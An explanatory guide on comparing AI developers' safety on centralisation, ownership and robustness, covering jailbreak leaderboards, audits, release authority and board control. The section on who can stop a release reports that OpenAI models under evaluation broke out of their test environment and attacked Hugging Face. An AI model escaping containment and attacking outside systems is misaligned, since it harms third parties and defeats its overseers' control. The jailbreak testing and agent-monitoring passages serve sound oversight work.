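# Comparing AI developers' safety approaches fairly on centralisation, ownership and robustness

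## What is compared when AI developers' safety is compared

Buyers, regulators, investors and reporters compare AI developers on safety, meaning how well companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep their large AI models from causing serious harm. Suppose a public health service wants an AI assistant to answer patients' questions and has bids from three suppliers. Supplier A reports that its model refused almost every harmful request in testing. Supplier B says that its product screens each answer before the patient sees it. Supplier C cites an expert ranking of AI companies that placed it above the other two. Even if all three claims are true, the service won't know which bid is safest, because A's claim is about a model, B's is about a product built around a model, and C's is about a company.

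A developer's safety approach is everything it does to keep its models from causing serious harm, including how it trains them, what policies it sets and who has the authority to make decisions. Safeguards are the part of this approach that applies to a deployed model, including trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on who holds an account. Outsiders learn about most of this from system cards and safety frameworks. A system card, which some companies call a model card, reports the tests the developer ran on a particular model. A safety framework sets out which capabilities the developer considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them.

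AI developers' safety frameworks have no common scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes OpenAI's framework as labelling a model "High capability" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Anthropic's framework assigns AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind's has Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at its Level 3 without definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant thresholds, because the company could not rule out that further testing would show it had. A buyer therefore can't tell from a stricter label whether the model is more dangerous or the company is more cautious.

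### Model, system and company

A model is the trained network. A deployed system is what the user interacts with, and it includes the model, the developer's standing instructions, filters, any tools such as web search, and rules about what each account may do. A company runs many models and systems at once, some only for its own staff, and makes the decisions about all of them.

Anthropic's current products show the difference between a model and a system. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version describes the pair as "two configurations" of one model. The question "how robust is Anthropic's best model?" therefore has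 at least two answers. The difference also affects testing. When Fable 5 came out in June, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered queries on some topics, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. Someone who scored Fable 5's reply to a question about hacking may well have been scoring Opus.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that even a setting as ordinary as search access changes a model's output. It warned that draft guidelines from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would miss such differences if they rely on API tests and focus on accuracy.

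Generalising from a system to the company that built it is a larger step. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion about the whole based on examining one part. They give several examples. An assessor may examine the flagship product and miss a riskier version built for one customer. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do damage inside software that lets it chain many tool calls. A company may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) open to theft, and a thief can run those weights without any of the service's filters.

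Google DeepMind is an example of the mismatch. In July 2026 it placed third of nine companies, with a C, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which experts grade from documents and company surveys. The same month, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four companies' flagship models with the same collection of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one field of misuse, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A random search found 18 universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

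The two results are compatible because the Index panel graded governance, disclosure and planning, among much else, while the leaderboard tested one product's defences against a few kinds of misuse. Alibaba Cloud shows the reverse pattern, though less strongly. The Index credits it with better benchmark results than expected, but it had published no safety framework and its overall grade was a D-. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* concludes that the grades are more useful for judging vendors than for ranking products.

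The health service mostly needs an assessment of the system, since that is what patients will use. But Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, estimate that a major model is released roughly every 110 days, so the model chosen for a three-year contract will probably be replaced before the contract ends. They also judge that findings about a model go out of date fastest, as attack methods and designs change, and that findings about governance last longest. A long contract therefore also calls for a separate assessment of the company.

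### Centralisation, ownership, robustness

Centralisation is how far a developer concentrates its safety work and safety decisions in one place. It covers where safety staff work, who decides on a release, and who writes the rules for a model's behaviour. A developer can centralise some of these and not others. For example, a company might spread its safety researchers across product teams but leave every release decision to one executive. It isn't obvious whether more centralisation is better, because a single safety office can stop a bad release if it is strong but may let it through if it is weak.

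Ownership has two senses that people often confuse. One is legal control of the company, whether by founders, shareholders, a parent group or a non-profit. The other is accountability within the company, where the risk owner is the person who must answer for a given risk, such as the misuse of a model for biological weapons. Knowing who holds the shares doesn't help identify that person. Buyers will also face confusion, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes, over whether a system's developer or its purchaser should be accountable for it. The health service can settle some of that in its contract, but it can't decide from outside who owns a risk within the supplier.

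Robustness is how well a model and its safeguards behave as intended when someone tries to make them fail. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of harmful requests on which an attack worked.

Centralisation, ownership and robustness are only one way to divide the subject. The Future of Life Institute uses 37 indicators in six domains, and none of them is called centralisation. The nearest are "Company Structure & Mandate", which covers whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit, and "Risk Governance", which covers risk ownership and independent oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Some things that matter to a health service, above all patient privacy, do not fit well under centralisation, ownership or robustness.

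The three dimensions also differ in how they can be studied, since only robustness is routinely measured by experiment. A tester can attack ten models in a week and count the successful attacks, but nobody can run the same experiment on a chain of command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that audits of organisational safety are not common, and Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments focus heavily on technical systems, often only on models. A comparison may therefore give too much weight to robustness, which is reported in numbers, and too little to centralisation and ownership, which are described in words.

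### Four kinds of evidence

Company self-reports include system cards, safety frameworks and launch announcements. They can contain information that only the developer has. Anthropic, for instance, said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Only the operator of the service has the traffic data behind such a figure, so outsiders can't check it. Brundage and colleagues add that readers can rarely tell from public information what the exact conditions of a test were, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. A self-report is good evidence of what a company says it did and what it has publicly committed to.

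Scoring companies' documents produces marks that can be compared across many companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from eight promises that companies made to the US government. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was about 53%. A zero means only that the search found no sufficient public documentation. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, and the researchers acknowledge that security concerns may lead companies to keep such practices private. I would read the scores on model weights as a measure of disclosure, because a company with strong but undisclosed protections scores the same as a company with none.

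Outside testers can observe a model's behaviour directly instead of relying on its developer's claims. Timm and colleagues, for example, ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts, and recorded the responses. Such a test can prove that a weakness exists, but the researchers say that a clean result does not guarantee security. The test also can't show why a safeguard failed or who approved the release. According to Brundage and colleagues' December 2025 account of the field, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

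An audit with inside access can address those questions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR also read a private version of the company's risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside testing would not have produced this disagreement, which concerned the company's own safety framework and relied on its internal data.

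The public, however, sees much less than the auditor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers get the conclusion but have to trust METR about much of the evidence behind it. Audits also vary in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from a few weeks' work on one system to continuous checking that could expose deliberate deception, and they think the top two are not yet feasible.

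### The order of work

A fair comparison of AI developers' safety starts with what carries the most risk, even when other evidence is easier to get. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors that the easiest thing to examine is often not the riskiest.

1. Name the decision. The health service is awarding a contract for an assistant that patients will use. A regulator choosing which company to inspect first could start from the same facts and reasonably arrive at a different order.

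2. Fix the object. For the service this means the exact product on offer, with its version, settings and safeguards written down, and the date. If it wants to judge the companies as well, it should do so separately and resist averaging the two verdicts.

3. Define each dimension so that evidence could answer it. "Is safety centralised?" is hopeless as a question to a bidder. "Who can stop a release, and who can overrule them?" is much better. Robustness needs a threat model, a statement of who attacks, what they want, what they may use and what counts as success. The service may worry more about a distressed patient coaxing out dangerous advice than about a weapons-builder, in which case the leaderboard's results bear on its choice only in part.

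4. Fix the protocol before looking at results. Every system should face the same requests, the same number of attempts and the same rules for judging the answers. Documents need this discipline too: Wang and colleagues applied one set of indicators and one cut-off date, the end of 2024, to all 16 companies.

5. Gather evidence of equal kind. Supplier A's own test figures don't belong in a column beside an outsider's figures for Supplier B. If only one bidder has let auditors in, the service can ask the others for similar access, or else rank all three on evidence it holds for all three. What it shouldn't do is mark down the audited company for problems that nobody has looked for elsewhere.

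6. Report the uncertainty. For models on which they found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues published a minimum estimated cost of finding one, which is a more careful statement than "unbreakable". METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, as Lorica reports. If the three bids overlap by that much, the service should record a tie on safety and choose on other grounds.

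## Centralisation of safety work and safety decisions

A bidder may centralise one part of its safety work and not another, so the health service needs separate evidence on team structure, release authority and behaviour rules. For team structure, the best evidence is a reporting line that shows who manages the people testing for dangerous capabilities, and whether that manager also has products to ship. For release authority, the health service needs a written procedure that names who recommends, who decides and who can reverse the decision, ideally with an example of a reversal. For behaviour rules, it needs a published document setting out whose instructions the model follows when the developer, the business customer and the user want different things.

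### Where safety staff sit

The Future of Life Institute asked companies in a survey to name their teams working mainly on technical safety research. Anthropic's list included alignment science, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), safeguards, and a "frontier red team" that probes its models for dangers. OpenAI described two groups, Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams and projects between them. Meta named one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security.

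Google DeepMind also returned the survey, but the Future of Life Institute lists no safety team for it. The same report credits Google DeepMind with a substantial record of safety research, so some people there must do safety work. xAI and Alibaba didn't reply. The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. At Alibaba it found two teams, one that works on the Qwen models and the wider group's security team. They may catch different failures, since the Qwen team can change how a model is trained and the security team can watch how customers use it. But Alibaba has no published safety framework, so outsiders can't tell which team decides if they disagree.

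The survey also asked how many technical staff each team had. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, which was "10+". Even a full set of numbers would have been hard to use, because the survey told companies to count each person once, under their primary team. An engineer on a product team who spends two days a week on safety filters would add nothing to the safety count. A company that spreads safety work across its teams will therefore appear to have fewer safety staff than one that puts the same people in a single department.

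"Safety" also covers very different jobs. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) listed a preparedness team that forecasts catastrophic risks, research teams that work on model reliability, and platform safety teams that write usage policies and act against customers who break them. Z.ai's ten or more people work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. The health service would learn very little from comparing their number with a count of Anthropic's interpretability researchers. A single headcount mixes staff who maintain filters with those who study the risks of future models, and the health service's patients will depend much more on the first group.

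### OpenAI's reorganisations since 2024

Organisation charts can go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's history shows. In December 2023 OpenAI adopted the first version of its safety framework, which created a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. It already had a Superalignment team, to which it had pledged 20% of its computing power. It dissolved that team in May 2024 after both leaders left, and dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October, when Miles Brundage, later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, resigned. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* gives this history. In April 2025 the company's most senior official for catastrophic risk stepped down, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

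In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its seven-person mission alignment team and moved the employees elsewhere. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company had created the team to promote its mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. TNW calls the team the successor to Superalignment, but Superalignment worked on how to control very capable models, and seven people could hardly have replaced a group with a claim on a fifth of the company's computing power. Tracking OpenAI's technical safety work by looking for the word "alignment" in team names would therefore wrongly suggest that the company replaced Superalignment in 2024 and lost the replacement in 2026.

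The largest changes came in July 2026. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of the month and assigned its subjects, such as biological and cyber risk, to senior staff in existing teams.

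OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports both accounts and notes that nobody disputes this arrangement. The disagreement is over whether several leaders with separate subjects and one boss are still a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

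Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that several more experienced people have also left OpenAI, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and former head of mission alignment Joshua Achiam. These departures suggest a loss of knowledge, and perhaps of people willing to object, but they don't show which tasks have stopped. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers containing models during research, monitoring them in internal use and protecting against misuse after release. A buyer should ask who now does each of those jobs, whatever the team is called.

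### Who can stop a release

The table gives the arrangements that the Future of Life Institute drew from company documents up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Who reviews the risk | Who decides | What the board can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer approves; the chief executive makes the ultimate determination | Receives the decision; must approve in one special case |
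| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | May reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | No role identified | No board committee named |
| Meta | Research or product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Chief AI Officer | Oversees compliance; power over releases not specified |
| xAI | No body named | Not defined | No oversight body named |
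| Alibaba | No published framework | No published framework | No published framework |

OpenAI has the most detailed procedure. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, staff first run automated tests on a new model and report the results. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, has not crossed it, or needs deeper study. If the model has reached the "High" level, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient.

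The group's recommendation goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group. The *Preparedness Framework* says the group has no power to "filibuster". The Future of Life Institute recommends removing leadership's ability to override the group. Because the group only gives advice, OpenAI would have to give it a decision to make as well as deleting the override clause. OpenAI published a further document in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach.

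Anthropic gives more authority to a single named role. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models based on risk assessments, oversees the safety policy and interprets it where it is unclear. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer, so the person approving releases also had a leading role in the research. Under the policy, staff can raise a breach with an executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member.

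The chief executive still has the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows from it, so a bidder in Anthropic's position should explain what happens when the chief executive approves something the officer has rejected. The special case in the table is when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk competitors already create. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must then also approve.

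These rights can change within weeks, so any description of who decides needs a version number and a date. The Institute's account of Anthropic is based on version 3.2 of the company's policy, from April, which newly allowed the Trust to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, its fifth version in under five months.

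The Institute found that the current version of Google DeepMind's framework does not identify a decision-maker. Under this version, the "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release. An earlier version gave examples of bodies that could approve a response to a dangerous capability, including an AGI Safety Council. The Institute concluded that it is unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Google DeepMind told the survey that it had fully implemented its framework, so the company may well have a clear internal chain of command, but the health service would have to ask to see it.

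Meta's framework is clearer about which individuals decide. Its Chief AI Officer, or a Director of Alignment and Risk who supports that officer, can ask for more tests or require more safeguards, and the Chief AI Officer approves a model's release. xAI's framework ties release to benchmark thresholds, but it also provides that a model's benefits may outweigh the risks a benchmark has identified, and it doesn't assign anyone to weigh them. Alibaba has signed a Chinese industry commitment to designate a leader for AI safety, but its signature doesn't establish who that leader is or whether they can stop anything.

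Strong power over public releases may not cover a company's own use of its models. OpenAI told the survey that outside safety tests finished only after broad internal deployment. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the new laws, covers internal deployment only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. Its *Preparedness Framework* goes somewhat further, covering agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance in capability.

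TNW reports that in 2026 OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A veto over public releases would not by itself have prevented this. In its survey answer, OpenAI describes a different control, in which another model reads the full record of what the company's internal coding agents do and alerts staff to actions that may break company rules or go against the user's intent.

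### Who sets the rules for the model's behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic both write the basic rules themselves and let others adjust some of them. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then the instructions of a business that builds a product on the model (a "developer"), then the user's. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to the business customer (an "operator"), then to the user. This ranking isn't strict, because users keep some protections that a business can't remove, such as being pointed to emergency services when a life is at risk.

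This division matters more to the health service, which would be the business customer, than who wrote the document. The service may want the assistant to discuss drug doses frankly with nurses and cautiously with patients. If such a setting is a default, the service can choose it and then has some responsibility for the result, but it has to accept any rule the developer has fixed. Within the same product, a developer can thus centralise rule-setting for the gravest harms and delegate it for ordinary ones.

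Behaviour rules and release decisions also overlap. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI moved persuasion risk out of the process that the Safety Advisory Group oversees. It now handles that risk through the Model Spec, bans on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. "Harmful manipulation" has since returned as a category in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers post-release monitoring to pre-release testing. Someone who looked only at release procedures could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had stopped addressing persuasion risk.

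Meta has promised its own model spec. The Future of Life Institute reports that the spec will cover topics including honesty, refusals and accepting shutdown, and that Meta will publish tests of how well its models follow it. Those tests would be useful because a published rule is only evidence of what the company intends. The Institute credits Anthropic with publishing both its behaviour document and its standing instructions to the model, which lets readers see the general rules and what a particular product adds to them. The health service should request the equivalent documents from Google DeepMind, xAI or Alibaba for the exact product on offer.

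Alibaba has released many Qwen models as downloadable weights, and anyone who runs one can replace its instructions or retrain it. If the service bought a Qwen-based assistant from another firm, that firm, rather than Alibaba, could have set most of the rules the service's patients encounter.

### Whether centralisation makes a company safer

People who favour a central safety team usually argue first that when one named team has the authority to judge whether a model is too dangerous, regulators, reporters and the company's own staff know whom to question afterwards. A central team also puts scarce expertise in one place, where someone can notice when biological and cyber risks are growing together. TNW reports a related argument about independence from critics of OpenAI's July merger, who say a safety team inside a research division has less leverage to delay a product than one that reports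 separately.

Chen argued for the merger by saying that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished and the launch date is set. TNW adds that staff can end up filing warnings with a central office where nobody acts on them, and that many security organisations have moved their analysts in with the engineers for this reason. Concentrated authority is also a single point of failure. If the same leadership appoints the advisers, funds their work and makes the final decision, as at OpenAI, one bad judgement by that leadership can get through every stage before the board.

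Both sides have a point, partly because they are talking about different things. A safety team could sit with the engineers and still have the right to take an objection to the board, which would give it early information and some independence. OpenAI's July changes are hard to place on a scale. Putting all the safety teams under one vice-president made them more centralised. Putting the same vice-president in charge of research made them less independent, and dividing Preparedness by subject, if that is what happened, spread the work out. The score would depend on which change the scorer weighted most.

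Two events at OpenAI, in a summer when its safety leadership was also changing, don't settle which structure is better either. The Hugging Face breakout went unnoticed for months while the company had a dedicated Preparedness team. In early August, days after the reported split, the company slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached what OpenAI called a critical threshold. Taken alone, that sequence would favour spreading the work out, but the August decision was the kind the *Preparedness Framework* was written to produce, and OpenAI has not said who made it.

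A comparison should therefore describe how centralised each company is but leave centralisation out of the safety score. The health service can still hold specific failings against a bidder. For example, if a company cannot name anyone with the power to stop a release, responsibility is unclear and nobody outside can check whether the person responsible did the job. That is a weakness whether the company is centralised or dispersed.

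### Five questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

A buyer who asks for a role, a rule or an event can compare the answers side by side. The answers below come from the documents and reports discussed above, and "ask" marks what the bidder would need to supply.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who manages the staff who test for catastrophic risk, and what else does that person's boss run? | Saachi Jain, under a vice-president who also has research (August 2026) | Several teams named in the survey; ask for the reporting line |
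| Who can stop a release, and who can go ahead anyway? | The chief executive decides and can reject the advisory group's advice; the board may reverse the decision | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves; the chief executive has the ultimate say; ask what happens if they disagree |
| What checks apply before staff use a new model widely? | Some internal agents fall under the framework; outside tests finished after broad internal use | Risk reports review past decisions to deploy internally; ask what happens beforehand |
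| Which behaviour rules can a customer change? | Defaults, but not OpenAI's fixed rules | Defaults, within Anthropic's limits and with some protections reserved for users |
| When did the company last hold back a model for safety reasons, and who decided? | August 2026; ask who decided | Mythos is open only to organisations that apply; ask who decided |

The chief executive makes the final release decision in most cases at both companies, so they are more alike in this respect than their job titles suggest. They differ more in whether that decision can be overruled. OpenAI's board has an explicit power to reverse it, while the Institute found it unclear whether Anthropic's board or Trust could veto one. The answers about staff are harder to compare, because OpenAI's dates from a public dispute in August and Anthropic's from a survey completed by early June. The health service should send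 both companies the same questions on the same day, and ask again before it renews the contract.

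## Ownership of the company and of its risks

Legal ownership matters to safety because it determines who chooses the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive who has the last word on releases. It also determines what the directors must take into account and who can sue them if they don't. This control is slow and indirect. Directors won't read the transcript in which a chatbot gave a patient the wrong dose. That is a risk owner's job, and a company with excellent directors may still have no risk owner.

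### Who chooses the directors

The table describes the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025 and the one Anthropic adopted when it listed on the stock market in November 2026.

| Company | Who elects and removes the directors | What the directors must weigh | Who could enforce that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven; the founders' special share decides the other three | Profit, the people affected and a stated public purpose | Stockholders |
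| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | The same three, but only the mission on safety and security | Stockholders; two state attorneys general, through the Foundation |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's stockholders elect Alphabet's board; two founders hold about half the votes | The interests of Alphabet and its stockholders | Alphabet's stockholders |
| Meta | Stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | The interests of Meta and its stockholders | Meta's stockholders |
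| xAI | SpaceX's stockholders, since February 2026; Elon Musk has control | The interests of SpaceX and its stockholders | SpaceX's stockholders |
| DeepSeek | Its private owners; the founder, Liang Wenfeng, has control | The company's interests, under Chinese law | Its shareholders |

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The other four developers have no such duty. xAI did until it gave up public benefit status in 2024, two years before SpaceX absorbed it.

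The duty is hard to enforce. Only stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting it, and under Delaware law they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit much easier to bring. A pension fund could easily hold the roughly 22,500 shares needed at the closing price of about $89 on 20 November. A patient harmed by a chatbot couldn't bring this suit but might have other legal claims. Even a qualifying stockholder would struggle to win, because the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, according to experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

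Anthropic divides control between two groups. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Existing trustees choose new trustees. The seven co-founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the general vote, enough to fill the other three seats and decide most other questions. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked shareholders to approve the co-founders' voting control before its IPO.

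Financial owners have much less say. Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, and neither stake carries a general vote. Members of the public can buy voting shares, but these normally can't outvote the founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two exceptions. If most of the founders can't agree, their share of the vote follows the public vote, and it disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

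OpenAI's Foundation appoints and can remove the operating company's directors, although it owned only about 26% of the company after the restructuring. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidential papers in June 2026 for a possible listing. A buyer should reread the voting rules if that listing goes ahead, since Anthropic's founders gained their special share through a listing.

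At both Meta and SpaceX, the controlling stockholder is also the chief executive, so a director who tried to restrain him on safety would be opposing the person who decides whether that director stays on the board.

### What happened when control was tested

In 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board had, on paper, nearly complete control of the company. Its duty was to the mission, and investors had no vote. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor, supplied its computing power and had offered to hire them. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

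The board had a legal right to dismiss Altman and used it, but it couldn't make the staff stay. Its stated reason was his lack of candour, not a dangerous model, so the episode is weak evidence about how a board would handle a safety dispute. It is better evidence that employees and a major supplier can veto a board's decision, even if the company's charter doesn't give them that power.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. The version they allowed in October kept the Foundation's right to appoint directors and added a rule that only the mission counts in decisions about safety and security. The attorneys general had this influence because a charity was giving up something valuable. Anthropic has no charity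 at the top of its structure, so officials would probably have less influence over a similar change there.

Anthropic's trust hasn't been through a public confrontation, but it has already had fewer directors on the board than it is entitled to. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, left on 22 May. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, then counted three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders, though he had trouble telling from the company's announcements who belonged to which group. In early October, the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026) still found an empty trust seat and noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive breaks ties. So for more than four months, the chief executive held the casting vote on a board where the trust was entitled to a majority.

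### Do special structures withstand commercial pressure?

Anthropic argued for a special structure in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it harms them, but the general public can't, and Anthropic expected AI to do the public an unusual amount of harm. Public benefit status allows directors to consider that harm but doesn't make them accountable to the people harmed. Anthropic therefore created a stockholder with no financial stake and gave it the power to elect and remove directors.

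Being a public benefit corporation might matter in a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's very high offer merely because they thought he would run the site badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

Critics doubt that the trust could hold out against Anthropic's stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that stockholders can apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic hasn't publicly shown the trust could do anything stockholders dislike. The trust's designers confirmed in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in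 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

The designers reply that this is a deliberate safeguard, because trustees who choose their own successors could also go wrong. Anthropic calls the trust an experiment, and the designers meant the required majority to grow as the trust gained power. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of bad faith, but the trust is still weakest when the founders and staff agree, which is also when an outside check would be most useful.

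The choice of trustees also raises doubts about how well they can judge AI safety. The first five included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group. The four in office in October 2026 were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be good judges of character and of public risk, but Mowshowitz describes them as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can influence a release only through the directors they pick and the advice they give.

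Commercial pressure can also influence the company regardless of its share structure. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and Zinner puts the amount due in the 12 months after September at $70.7 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Directors who want to delay a profitable model have to consider those bills, no matter who elected them. Zinner cautions that the existence of suppliers' contractual rights doesn't show that any of them has used those rights to apply pressure.

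Defenders can point out that Anthropic, according to the Future of Life Institute, forfeited a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. This supports their argument only a little, because determined founders could have made the same choice without a trust.

The Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally. Only two of the four have special legal structures, so on this issue at least, legal form made no visible difference. Some of the weakened pledges may have been unrealistic from the start, and Anthropic published long explanations for its change. A buyer could reasonably give some credit for a trust or foundation that has the power to intervene, and much more if the company can show a decision that the trust or foundation changed.

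### A named person for each risk

In ordinary risk management, the owner of a risk is the person who is responsible for it and has the authority to manage it. Suppose a hospital lists its chief pharmacist as the owner of medication errors in its risk register. She has to know how often errors happen, choose the controls, warn the board when errors pass an agreed level, and explain herself if a patient is hurt. If the hospital will blame her for errors but she can't change the controls, she doesn't really own the risk.

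High-risk industries usually separate a risk's owner from the risk officer, who advises and challenges her, and from the internal auditor, who checks whether the controls work. At an AI developer, the owner of the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon should be able to order better filters or delay access, and someone else should question her decisions.

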